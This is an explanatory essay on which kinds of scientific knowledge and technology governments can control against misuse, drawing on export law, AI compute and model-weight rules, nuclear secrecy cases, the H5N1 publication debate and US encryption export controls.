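# Which kinds of scientific knowledge and technology are easiest to control against misuse

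## What does it mean to control knowledge or technology?

Governments restrict access to some knowledge and machines to prevent misuse, which includes making weapons, mounting attacks and repressing people, whether by a state or a smaller group. The restrictions include secrecy for laboratory results, vetting of foreign students and inspection of nuclear plants. The most widely used are export controls, legal rules that require a firm or person to get a licence before sending an item, software or technical information to certain countries, firms or people. Officials have applied these rules to centrifuges, viruses and encryption programs, and more recently to the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and to the trained models themselves. Some of these things are much harder to keep from spreading than others.

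Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, with both civilian and military applications. On their account, dual use causes problems because it changes the information states need when they design arms control agreements, not simply because it exists.

### Theory, methods, know-how and equipment

Suppose a government wants to stop people from performing a certain piano sonata. The theory behind any performance is the physics of a struck string and the rules of harmony, which explain why the sonata sounds as it does and apply to all other music too. The published method is the score, which sets out every note in order and which anyone with a photocopier can reproduce. The know-how is the practical skill of playing, which a pianist learns from teachers and years of practice. Scholars call the part of this know-how that nobody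 can fully write down tacit knowledge. The equipment is the piano, which is heavy and expensive and comes from a small number of factories.

Scientific principles, written instructions, skills and equipment differ in how easily they can be controlled. A censor who wanted to stop people playing the piano, for example, could not suppress acoustics without also suppressing much of physics. People could replace confiscated scores with photocopies. Teachers could refuse to give lessons, but nobody can make a trained pianist forget how to play. Pianos would be the easiest to ration, provided that people did not accept electronic keyboards as substitutes.

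Blocking one of the four may be enough, since instructions are of little use to someone who lacks the skill to follow them. Some evidence suggests that this holds for weapons. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reviewed past cases involving nuclear, biological and conventional arms. It concluded that transfers of software and technical data mattered but often had limited effect without knowledge and hands-on assistance, and that all of these often had even less effect without the physical goods. It also warns that the contributions are hard to separate in any single case. The 1976 Bucy report, by a US defence panel, argued that know-how deserved more protection than finished products.

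Now suppose that a pianist records the sonata. Making the recording takes a pianist, a piano and a studio, but listening to it takes none of them, and copies, like copies of the score, cost almost nothing. Model weights, the numbers that training fixes and that make up a working AI model, are similar. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, but the result is a file. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single copy can run on relatively little computing power, which makes it extremely difficult to detect where copies are running. So a government can control large, visible equipment before the file exists, but afterwards it has to control something closer to a text. Copied weights also give the user more than a copied recording does. A recording plays one piece, whereas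 a model responds to requests that nobody made during its training, so whoever copies the weights gets something nearer to the pianist's skill than to one performance.

### What a control is for, and against whom

A control can aim to prevent a user from ever acquiring a capability, or only to delay the user so that others have time to build defences or keep a lead. It can also allow the capability but aim to keep its use visible or conditional, as when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor a country's civilian nuclear plants. Judging a control requires knowing its aim, because a rule that fails to prevent acquisition may still have delayed it.

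*Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, lists the goals a little differently: stopping hostile development and use; controlling access to materials, equipment and knowledge; and promoting safe handling. The list omits delay, which is often the most a controller can hope for against a determined state.

Controlling what states can do differs from controlling what small groups can do. A state can pay for a substitute, train its own engineers, run front companies and wait. It also has territory and a government that others can threaten or bargain with, and Harris and colleagues say deterrence, defence and reprisal played a major part in preventing nuclear use for almost seventy years. Those tools work much less well when an attack is hard to trace, as with biological and computer attacks. A small group usually cannot build what it lacks. In *Concluding Observations*,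 Harris judges that a working, deliverable nuclear weapon requires a dedicated national programme, although a group without state backing might manage a "dirty bomb", which only scatters radioactive material.

Sprinkle (2013), in *Innovation, Dual use, and Security*, drew a similar distinction for new biological and chemical techniques. A terrorist group would have found them far beyond its abilities without help from a state or a company, while a determined state might have succeeded over time. That judgement is more than a decade old, and the skill these techniques demand can change. But it shows why controls on equipment may stop a group and only slow a state. Controls on information can fail against both, because a group needs only one leaked copy and a state may already have had spies in the laboratory. Sastry and colleagues also worry that rules on informational goods mostly bind law-abiding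 and domestic users, while foreigners and criminals ignore them.

### Goods, software and technology in export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US Export Administration Regulations, which illustrate how lawyers handle these distinctions. The August 2026 version of BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. A commodity is any article, material or supply other than software or technology. Software is one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. Technology is the information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item, and it may take any form, including a blueprint, a conversation or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

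BIS sorts its Commerce Control List into ten subject categories, such as electronics and computers, and divides each into five groups: equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Electronics is category 3, so codes beginning with 3B cover machines for making or testing electronics, and codes beginning with 3E cover information about electronics.

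Method and know-how both fall under "technology", but BIS separates them in one definition. "Build-to-print" technology lets an already capable manufacturer make a part from engineering drawings without the supplier's help and without learning the design method or the detailed manufacturing know-how.

A licence is permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular export, re-export or other regulated activity. A licence requirement does not necessarily ban an export, because officials decide case by case. They consider the destination, the recipient and the intended use, and may approve, refuse or attach conditions. Before refusing, BIS sends the applicant a letter giving its reason, and the refusal follows 45 days after the date of the letter unless BIS accepts a counter-argument from the applicant. Standing permissions, known as License Exceptions, let some exports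 go ahead without an application.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts some conversations inside the United States as exports. Under *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chemist on a work visa studies controlled process drawings in a Boston laboratory, the drawings legally count as exported to her home country. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt, and the usual license applicants are universities, biochemical firms, high-technology research institutions and the medical and computer sectors.

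According to University of Pittsburgh guidance, a foreign person in the United States needs no licence to operate a controlled machine, but may need one to receive its technology or source code. Renting chips over a network from a data centre in another country creates a related gap in control, since the customer gets the computing power without the chips crossing a border.

These rules are hard to enforce because, as Bromley and Maletta note, a drawing attached to an email or a remark at a workshop leaves little physical trace. Authorities therefore struggle to prevent unlawful transfers or prove them afterwards, and they rely heavily on companies and universities to know the rules and police themselves.

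US export controls normally don't cover published information. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example through libraries, open conferences or public websites. The rule also counts submitting a manuscript with the intention of publishing it. BIS separately exempts fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A researcher may therefore need a licence to explain an unpublished technique to one foreign colleague, but not to post it publicly.

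The usual argument for exempting published information from export controls is that nobody can recall a paper once readers have downloaded it. Critics also regard such controls as threats to academic freedom and free speech. The US still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that are ready to feed into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame. Such files require very little skill to use, so publishing one helps someone make a gun much more than publishing a description would. Not all governments treat publication as the US does. Kanetake reports in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security* that the Dutch government issued an export licence in April 2012 for manuscripts on modified H5N1 influenza.

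Model weights, which are files of numbers, fit this scheme awkwardly. In January 2025 BIS created an entry, 4E091, that classified the weights of certain advanced models as computer technology, in the same group as blueprints. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, a measure BIS used as a proxy for performance. It did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A developer could therefore exempt a model by publishing its weights, and *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for this reason that the rule was largely symbolic. The August 2026 definitions still refer to 4E091, but that doesn't prove BIS applies the entry.

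### Two proposed lists of criteria

Legal categories tell an exporter which form to fill in. They do not predict which controls will hold. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist on chemical and biological weapons, tried to supply that prediction in a book he edited, *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, which MIT Press published in 2012, the year after his death. Earlier risk assessments had concentrated on materials and equipment, and Tucker thought this inadequate because technology also consists of people, processes and know-how. His team judged how governable a technology was by five criteria:

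- embodiment, or whether the technology consists mainly of hardware or of intangible information
- maturity
- convergence, the number of scientific disciplines it brings together
- rate of advance
- international diffusion

They scored the danger separately, by how accessible the technology was, how easy to misuse, how much harm could follow and how soon.

The contributors used the scheme to rate fourteen contemporary biological and chemical technologies as high, medium or low. Only chemical microprocessing devices, which are miniature reactors for making chemicals, rated high on both danger and governability. Michael Moodie, reviewing the book in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, admired its rigour but noted that the ratings had to be subjective, and wondered whether an equally expert group would have reached the same ones. Embodiment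 was also hard to rate, and one contributor, Alexander Kelle, objected that DNA both encodes information and is a tangible thing. Sprinkle remarks that the microprocessing devices, although solid hardware, could make useful quantities of a weapon chemical in a very small space, with nothing for remote sensors to detect.

Sastry and colleagues started with computing power and asked why it might be a good place to govern AI. They argued that it has four useful properties. It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because its owner can deny it to one user while supplying others, and nobody else can use a chip's capacity while one user occupies it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply is also concentrated. When they wrote, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced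 AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produced. They then rated the other ingredients of AI on the same properties.

| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

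The authors acknowledge that data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, that training might be spread across many smaller sites, and that a narrow model trained with little computing power could still be dangerous. They also concede that their choice to study deep learning, a kind of AI that needs unusually large amounts of computing power, tilts the analysis towards their conclusion. Their ratings are a forecast about controls that had barely begun when they wrote. The record of those controls is the proper test of the ratings, as it is of Tucker's scores.

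### Seven tests

Both lists include much that a controller needs to know, but both leave things out. The seven questions below draw on both lists. The middle columns give the answers for the piano and the recording, and the last column gives the nearest criterion or property.

| Test | The piano | The recording | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder withhold it? | Yes, by locking the room | Until the first leak | Embodiment; excludability |
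| What does a copy cost? | As much as another piano | Almost nothing | Embodiment; excludability |
| Can an outsider detect possession? | Usually: it is bulky and loud | Hardly ever | Detectability; quantifiability |
| How many suppliers exist? | A few factories | Everyone with a copy | Diffusion; concentrated supply |
| Are there substitutes? | An electronic keyboard, at some loss | Another pianist's recording | Diffusion; concentrated supply |
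| Does it need continuing supply? | Tuning and new strings | No | None |
| Can an observer tell harmful use from ordinary use? | Only by listening | Yes, the file holds one piece | None |

The table has no separate rows for Tucker's maturity and rate of advance because they affect how long any answer stays true. Convergence affects how many kinds of specialist a would-be user must recruit. Substitutes matter most when they come from outside the controlling country's reach, which trade officials call foreign availability. Continuing supply lets the controller restrict use even after a sale, since a seller can stop servicing a machine years after delivery but has no similar control over a file.

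Building on a 2006 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, Harris ranks nuclear technology as the most governable, information technology as the least, and biology between them. When she wrote, fifteen countries had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and fewer than ten supplied that technology or reactors. For biology, the export-control group of supplier states listed more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment. For computer attacks there was no special material to list, and about fifteen billion devices were online. Her ranking is what one would expect from the tests on suppliers and substitutes, though it is only a rough first check. Detection varies even within nuclear technology, because work with nuclear material leaves traces while work on a bomb's other components has no obvious signature.

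Nuclear technology also differs from other technologies in ways that weaken this comparison. It began as a government weapons project with few civilian uses, and its destructive power was plain from 1945, so governments may have tried harder to control it. CISSM (2023), a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes today's emerging technologies as largely intangible and driven by private firms that often resist government control, so both their form and the politics around them make control harder.

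The last test may be the hardest to pass. Richard Danzig, a former senior US policymaker, wrote in his foreword to Tucker's book that biological and chemical weapons technologies are each like conjoined twins with one set of vital organs, so nobody can kill the evil twin without losing the good one. AI chips pose a similar problem. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. Learning that would require its owners to monitor and report what their customers compute, and to separate AI work from everything else on the same machines, with some loss of privacy.

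## Can a scientific theory or a published experiment be kept secret?

US export rules exempt almost all published science. The one large exception in US law is for nuclear weapons information, and the government has tried to enforce that restriction against private citizens as well as its own staff. Nuclear secrecy is therefore the longest test of whether ideas can be kept secret. Biology is a shorter test, and officials there began to argue about secrecy only after scientists had finished their experiments.

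### Ideas that are secret from the start

In August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the first Atomic Energy Act created a category called Restricted Data. In the 1954 version of the Act, the category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Data stay in the category until the government releases them.

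Official information ordinarily becomes secret when an authorised official decides that it needs protection, but Restricted Data needs no such decision. As Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*, anything that fits the definition is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and the government can only declassify it or move it to another category. The rule also covers private work, so a physicist at home, with no government job or papers, could create a secret by working out and writing down information that fits the definition. In *'Born Classified'*, the lawyer James Goodale (1979) wrote that under this theory the government did not have to show in court that anyone had classified the information, leaked it or taken it from an official file.

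Senator McMahon's bill of December 1945, the first draft of the Act, would have left basic nuclear science unrestricted and controlled only the related technical information. Legislators found it too hard to separate the two, and the final Act controlled both.

Export law later drew roughly the line that Congress had given up on. In *The Current Legal Basis for Controls on the "Export" of Technical Information* (1984), Cinquegrana and Shepherd, two Justice Department lawyers, distinguished "research information", produced to understand a phenomenon, from "development information", produced to make a product or run a process. The export regulations of the time covered only development information, while the Atomic Energy Act covered both. The lawyers saw a dilemma in the export approach, because officials decided whether to control information by how far it had moved from pure research toward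 production, although they controlled it because of its value to an adversary.

### What three physicists designed from open sources

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how much protection this secrecy gave. American analysts worried about the "Nth country", meaning the next state to build a bomb. The laboratory asked whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about weapons could produce a credible design using only unclassified literature (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*).

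The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. They began working half-time on the project in May 1964. Robert Selden joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden had taken one semester of it, and he found his job interview strange because the interviewer did not mind how little he knew.

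They could read anything in the open literature and ask the laboratory to run unclassified calculations, but they could not talk to weapons designers about the work. They sent every technical question in writing through one editor, so that nobody could reveal an answer through their reaction. They also recorded possible leaks, including an unusual paperweight on a colleague's desk that they never asked about. They needed security clearances because their own ideas would be Restricted Data.

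The three spent about three person-years on the project and submitted their final report in December 1966. The "test" in April 1967 was hypothetical, and laboratory staff calculated what the device would have done. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the reports, later told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records. The yield would have been of the same order as that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fulton's *Briefing on Nth Country Study* (1967), a State Department memo, called the design workable and noted that the result had fairly serious implications for arms control.

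Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, ran the three physicists' design through Livermore's own computer codes, got different results, and wrote that confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Censors have cut much of their critique, so the size of the disagreement remains secret. The physicists thought their fission bomb was credible without a test explosion, but saw no way to design a hydrogen bomb without one.

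The rules also removed the most expensive part of the problem, manufacture and procurement, because the physicists were to assume that any material could be made into any shape. Another Livermore employee estimated that the plant to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. A state that chose uranium instead would need enrichment equipment, such as centrifuges, with export problems of its own.

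It is hard to say whether the experiment made bomb design look too easy or too difficult. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have succeeded, since the laboratory selected strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. They had Livermore's computers, and a committee of its senior staff stood in for the people who would have done their experiments. But two of them worked part-time, they had no colleagues to criticise their ideas in conversation, and they chose the harder of the two routes to a fission bomb partly because it was more interesting. Eby and Germain remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results. A state with good physicists could probably have done at least as well in the 1960s, and the open literature has grown since then.

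The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier, but still thinks design information deserves special protection. Government officials evidently agree that design information should be protected. When the Department of Energy released the reports, its reviewers removed the list of unclassified publications that the physicists had used. Each publication was public, but the list would have helped a reader find the relevant ones.

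### The *Progressive* case

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, tested the same idea in public. In early 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act and won a temporary order blocking publication on 9 March, then a preliminary injunction later that month. Judge Warren, the federal district judge who granted the injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), believed that no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

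The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same material. The government answered that public information could become dangerous once someone put it together. Warren found some concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and he thought that Morland had needed skill to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He did not regard the article as a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many talented scientists, but he worried that it might let a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys" and build one sooner. He accepted that a delay could matter even if other countries would succeed eventually, and he reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine could be corrected later, unlike a nuclear war.

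The secret then turned out to be in two detailed weapons reports that had been declassified by mistake and had stood for several years on open library shelves at Los Alamos, New Mexico, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The magazine asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction, but Warren refused in June 1979. He held that the mistake did not legally put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign agent had read them. He also dismissed several newspaper and magazine articles as speculation, because they mentioned the key concepts too vaguely to confirm them.

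The distinction between speculation and confirmation is valid, but it also counted against the government. A reader who finds five accounts of a hydrogen bomb does not know which to believe, and a Justice Department lawsuit over one of them strongly suggests that it is the accurate one.

In September the *Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper in the same state, printed a letter on the hydrogen bomb by Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the Justice Department dropped the case the next day, citing the letter's publication. An order against one magazine could no longer keep the information secret. In their motion to dismiss, quoted in the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, government lawyers described some of the secret court filings as more sensitive than Morland's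 article and asked the court to let them protect the material.

The injunction had lasted about six months and cost the magazine $150,000 in legal fees. No higher court ruled on the injunction, so the born-classified rule survived, and it remained unclear whether the government may use the rule to silence people who have worked only from public sources.

### Two papers on influenza

Biologists have no equivalent of Restricted Data for their ordinary research, so officials had to improvise when two groups showed that the H5N1 bird flu virus could be altered to spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced his results at a meeting in Malta in September 2011 and sent a manuscript to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent a similar one to *Nature*.

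The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee on research that people could misuse. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions, so that health officials would know the virus could become a pandemic threat, but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

Three months later the board changed its mind, for reasons given in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The scientists had revised their manuscripts and clarified what the altered viruses could do, and most members now thought the papers would not enable near-term misuse. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. Members also feared that if the United States withheld information of value to countries where the virus circulates, those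 countries would become less willing to cooperate. The board voted to support publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 to 6, though it still wanted some details left out. In a public statement, NSABB (2012) gave its general test, which is that communication should be free unless people could directly misuse the information to create a significant and immediate risk.

The six dissenters applied much the same test to Fouchier's paper and got the opposite answer. They thought it was immediately enabling, and they doubted the benefit, because viruses in nature might evolve along different paths and existing surveillance could not catch a new strain in time. The disagreement was mainly about the facts, particularly how dangerous the altered virus was. The public could not judge the danger because some of the evidence was secret.

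The Dutch government, surprised by the American debate, used export control instead. According to van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, officials saw it as the only instrument they had. They told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to a foreign journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

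Erasmus challenged the procedure in court, but in September 2013 a lower court upheld the demand for a licence. *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, from CIDRAP News, reported that similar Dutch studies would therefore need one too. The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in June 2015 because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no case to bring, not because the court thought the government was wrong. Van der Bruggen, writing two months later, found the legal basis for licensing publications still unclear. In a parliamentary answer in the 2015–16 session, the Dutch government still maintained that export-control law placed a duty on researchers before they published such results. It also conceded that a biological attack was not very likely, partly because an effective weapon is technically very complex to make.

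### Publishing to some readers and not others

Both sides of the NSABB vote wanted a way to share sensitive details with people who had a legitimate need for them, without publishing them, but warned that this raised complicated legal questions. Physicists had already run such a system. Quist recounts that in June 1940 Gregory Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a committee to review papers on nuclear fission before publication. The committee sent sensitive papers to a small number of researchers, and journals would print them later with the original date so that authors did not lose credit. The system suited a small field whose members mostly knew one another and shared an enemy.

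Biologists now have a way to share restricted research with people they do not know. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could disguise dangerous proteins from the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. The team described the problem and a partial fix but withheld some data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an organisation based in Geneva, manages access to this material. Applicants give their identity, institution and purpose, and biosecurity experts review the request. Those who succeed sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The material is in tiers, so an applicant can receive the less hazardous parts without the rest.

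Such a system would still fail if a single approved reader leaked the details. But it overcomes the NSABB majority's strongest objection, because the people who build defences can get the details.

### The Corson panel and the 1985 directive

American universities had faced a broader version of this problem during the Cold War. In the mid-1970s the Defense Department, worried that the Soviet Union was building weapons with American science, proposed extensive controls on scientific and technical information. It drew up a list of militarily critical technologies. In *The Critical Technologies Approach* (1990), Fogleman and Viator, two lawyers who supported the goal of protecting the American lead, report that the classified version ran to more than 700 pages, with 10,000 pages of supporting documents. Scientists could not see those details, so they could not be sure whether they were allowed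 to publish. Defense officials had found military significance in Apple computers, dialysis machines and grain.

A panel of the National Academy of Sciences, led by the physicist Dale Corson, examined the question in 1982. It concluded that most university research should stay open, and that the country would gain more from staying ahead than from hiding its work. It accepted restrictions only in a narrow grey area, where four conditions held together:

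- The field is moving quickly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- The work has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 made this preference for openness official policy in 1985. It left fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and made classification the way to control research when national security required it. That spared university scientists the vague middle category that Fogleman and Viator complain about. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Sam Weiss Evans says he thinks the policy is out of date.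 He argues that science and its possible misusers have changed since the 1980s, and that officials who watch only a list of known dangers will miss new ones.

Much of the trouble in the later cases arose because they did not meet Corson's fourth condition. The United States was not the only source of the flu results, since two laboratories had obtained comparable findings at about the same time and the more worrying manuscript came from Rotterdam. It was also one of five countries that had built a hydrogen bomb by 1979. The panel's conditions have a gap, however, because they concern the Soviet Union, a state that could repeat most experiments for itself. A small group may gain much more than a state does from a clear published method, so a paper could fail the panel's third condition and still be dangerous.

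### Does rediscovery make secrecy pointless?

Opponents of secrecy often argue that what one laboratory finds, another soon will, so hiding a result slows honest scientists for no benefit. The discovery of fission fits this argument. Two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, laboratories in other countries soon confirmed it, and by March 1939 physicists had good reason to think that a bomb might be possible. The physicist Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, had begun asking colleagues in February to withhold their results, but the French group led by Frédéric Joliot did not join in, and this first attempt at secrecy failed.

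Szilard's second attempt worked better. In 1940 American scientists withheld several papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would be excellent for slowing the neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist writes that the German programme might have been significantly different had its scientists seen the American result, though this is uncertain because Germany lacked other things too. The episode still weakens the argument that secrecy fails because others will rediscover the result, since the Germans looked for the answer and missed it, and an open paper would have shown them their mistake.

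Judge Warren gave another example from the same years, in which French physicists left an important step out of an equation for the chain reaction. Nobody noticed for about a year, although the step seems elementary now. He also noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb about twenty-six years after the first American test. That is weaker evidence that secrecy works, since by his own account the bomb also requires a large industry.

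Rediscovery is most likely when several teams are already working on the same question with ordinary methods, as they were with fission and H5N1. It is also likely once people know that an answer exists. Livermore's three physicists listed this knowledge among their advantages over scientists in the Second World War, who had not been sure that a bomb could be built. Governments can rarely hide the existence of an answer for long, because a bomb test or a public health warning reveals it. Secrecy works better for a particular result that a rival believes it already has, or for the mistakes and dead ends that a newcomer would otherwise have to repeat.

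The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. The graphite result needed to stay secret only until the war ended. In the H5N1 case, the delay gave the researchers time to clarify their results, but it also kept the mutations from the health officials who wanted to look for them. The government held up *The Progressive*'s article for six months, which seems to have achieved very little because nobody was using the time to build a defence.

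Computers are making some kinds of rediscovery much faster. Evans describes a drug company whose researchers usually trained software to avoid toxic molecules. When they reversed the aim, the software proposed 40,000 probably lethal molecules in under six hours, including a known nerve agent. Somebody would still have to make a molecule to use it as a weapon. But withholding the list would achieve little if another team could generate a similar one in an afternoon, so a government would have to control the software as well.

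## Can algorithms be kept from spreading?

An algorithm is a procedure precise enough for a machine to follow. The fullest test of whether a government can stop one from spreading is the American effort to restrict strong encryption from the 1970s to 2000. Strong encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies learned a great deal by intercepting foreign communications, so they wanted as few people as possible to use strong encryption.

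### Limits on key length

Cryptography was almost entirely a military subject until the 1970s. IBM then designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and a few academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Whitfield Diffie, one of those academics, and Susan Landau write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the government wanted the kind of power over cryptography that the born-classified rule gave it over nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints on research, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion.

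Warnings worked no better. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how an NSA employee unofficially told a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers on public-key cryptography might break export law. Stanford consulted its lawyers, and the talk went ahead.

Officials therefore tried to control products instead of papers. No statute limited the encryption that Americans could use at home, but the State Department classed encryption as a munition, so most foreign sales needed a licence that named the product and the customer. The law on munitions did not require officials to consider whether the buyer could get an equivalent elsewhere.

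They sorted products mainly by key length. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which a personal computer of the time could try in roughly a month. A 56-bit key, the length used in DES, has about 65,000 times as many, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years.

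Diffie and Landau doubt that the 40-bit limit pleased the agencies, even though it seems to favor eavesdroppers. Interception equipment must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. When few people encrypt, an encrypted message stands out. If many people encrypted even weakly, the equipment could no longer pick out the interesting messages and would fill its disks with uninteresting ones.

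Key length was also a poor way to tell military products from civilian ones, because a cipher that can protect a large bank transfer can protect a top-secret message equally well.

### Papers, books and foreign products

*Export Controls* (1996), a chapter by the same National Research Council committee, explains that officials could control encryption hardware much as they controlled ordinary munitions, but that software was harder to control. A disk holding an encryption program looks like any other disk, one copy abroad can produce unlimited further copies, and an algorithm can cross a border in a letter or in someone's head. The committee added that the governments the United States most wanted to spy on were also the least likely to respect American copyright.

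In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which combined well-known methods with keys far longer than the rules allowed. Someone else reportedly sent it overseas over the internet, and a federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before prosecutors dropped the case. Meanwhile MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government did not challenge the book.

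Export regulations soon made the loophole explicit. Karn (1997), in *Machine readable form*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, quoted the new rule. A printed book of encryption source code was not itself subject to control, but the same code on a disk still was. Activists used this loophole when a later version of PGP appeared in print. They bought the 12 volumes, which held 6,000 pages of code, carried them to Norway and scanned them back into electronic form, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*.

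Foreign companies were also selling encryption. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22 per cent more than in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES. The researchers judged foreign products comparable to American ones on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The survey's product count does not measure how many people used the products.

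The committee had been less impressed by foreign products three years earlier. It found a British program that accepted a one-character key, and several others whose keys were much weaker than advertised. It also noted that a January 1996 government study had found no general-purpose foreign software, such as a word processor, with built-in encryption. Users had to find and learn a separate program, and most did not bother.

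### Is source code speech?

According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, submitted the source code of an encryption algorithm called Snuffle to the State Department in June 1992, along with papers explaining it. He later challenged the controls in court, arguing that making him get a licence before he published his code violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

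The government answered that it controlled the code because of its function, not the ideas it expressed. Source code needs only routine conversion to run on a computer, so a person who receives it gets a working tool. Bernstein's side replied that cryptographers also use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations.

Bernstein won repeatedly in court. In August 1997 a district judge ruled that the regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint, or censorship before publication (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). The appeal court also ruled for him, on 6 May 1999 (FindLaw, *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy*, 1999). According to Grimmett's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001), two of the three judges agreed that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression. They objected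 that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, that some stages of the process had no firm deadline, and that no court could review a refusal. The third judge thought the rules governed conduct, because most people use source code to protect their messages and not to express anything.

The appeals court withdrew the decision in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The government issued new regulations in January 2000, the court sent the case back to the original judges, and in February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code. As with *The Progressive*, the dispute ended before the Supreme Court could rule on it.

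### What the controls achieved, and why they fell

Officials told the committee that they wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and expected to lose in the long run. By that standard, the controls did quite well. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, judge that they prevented widespread use of cryptography for forty of the fifty years they were in place.

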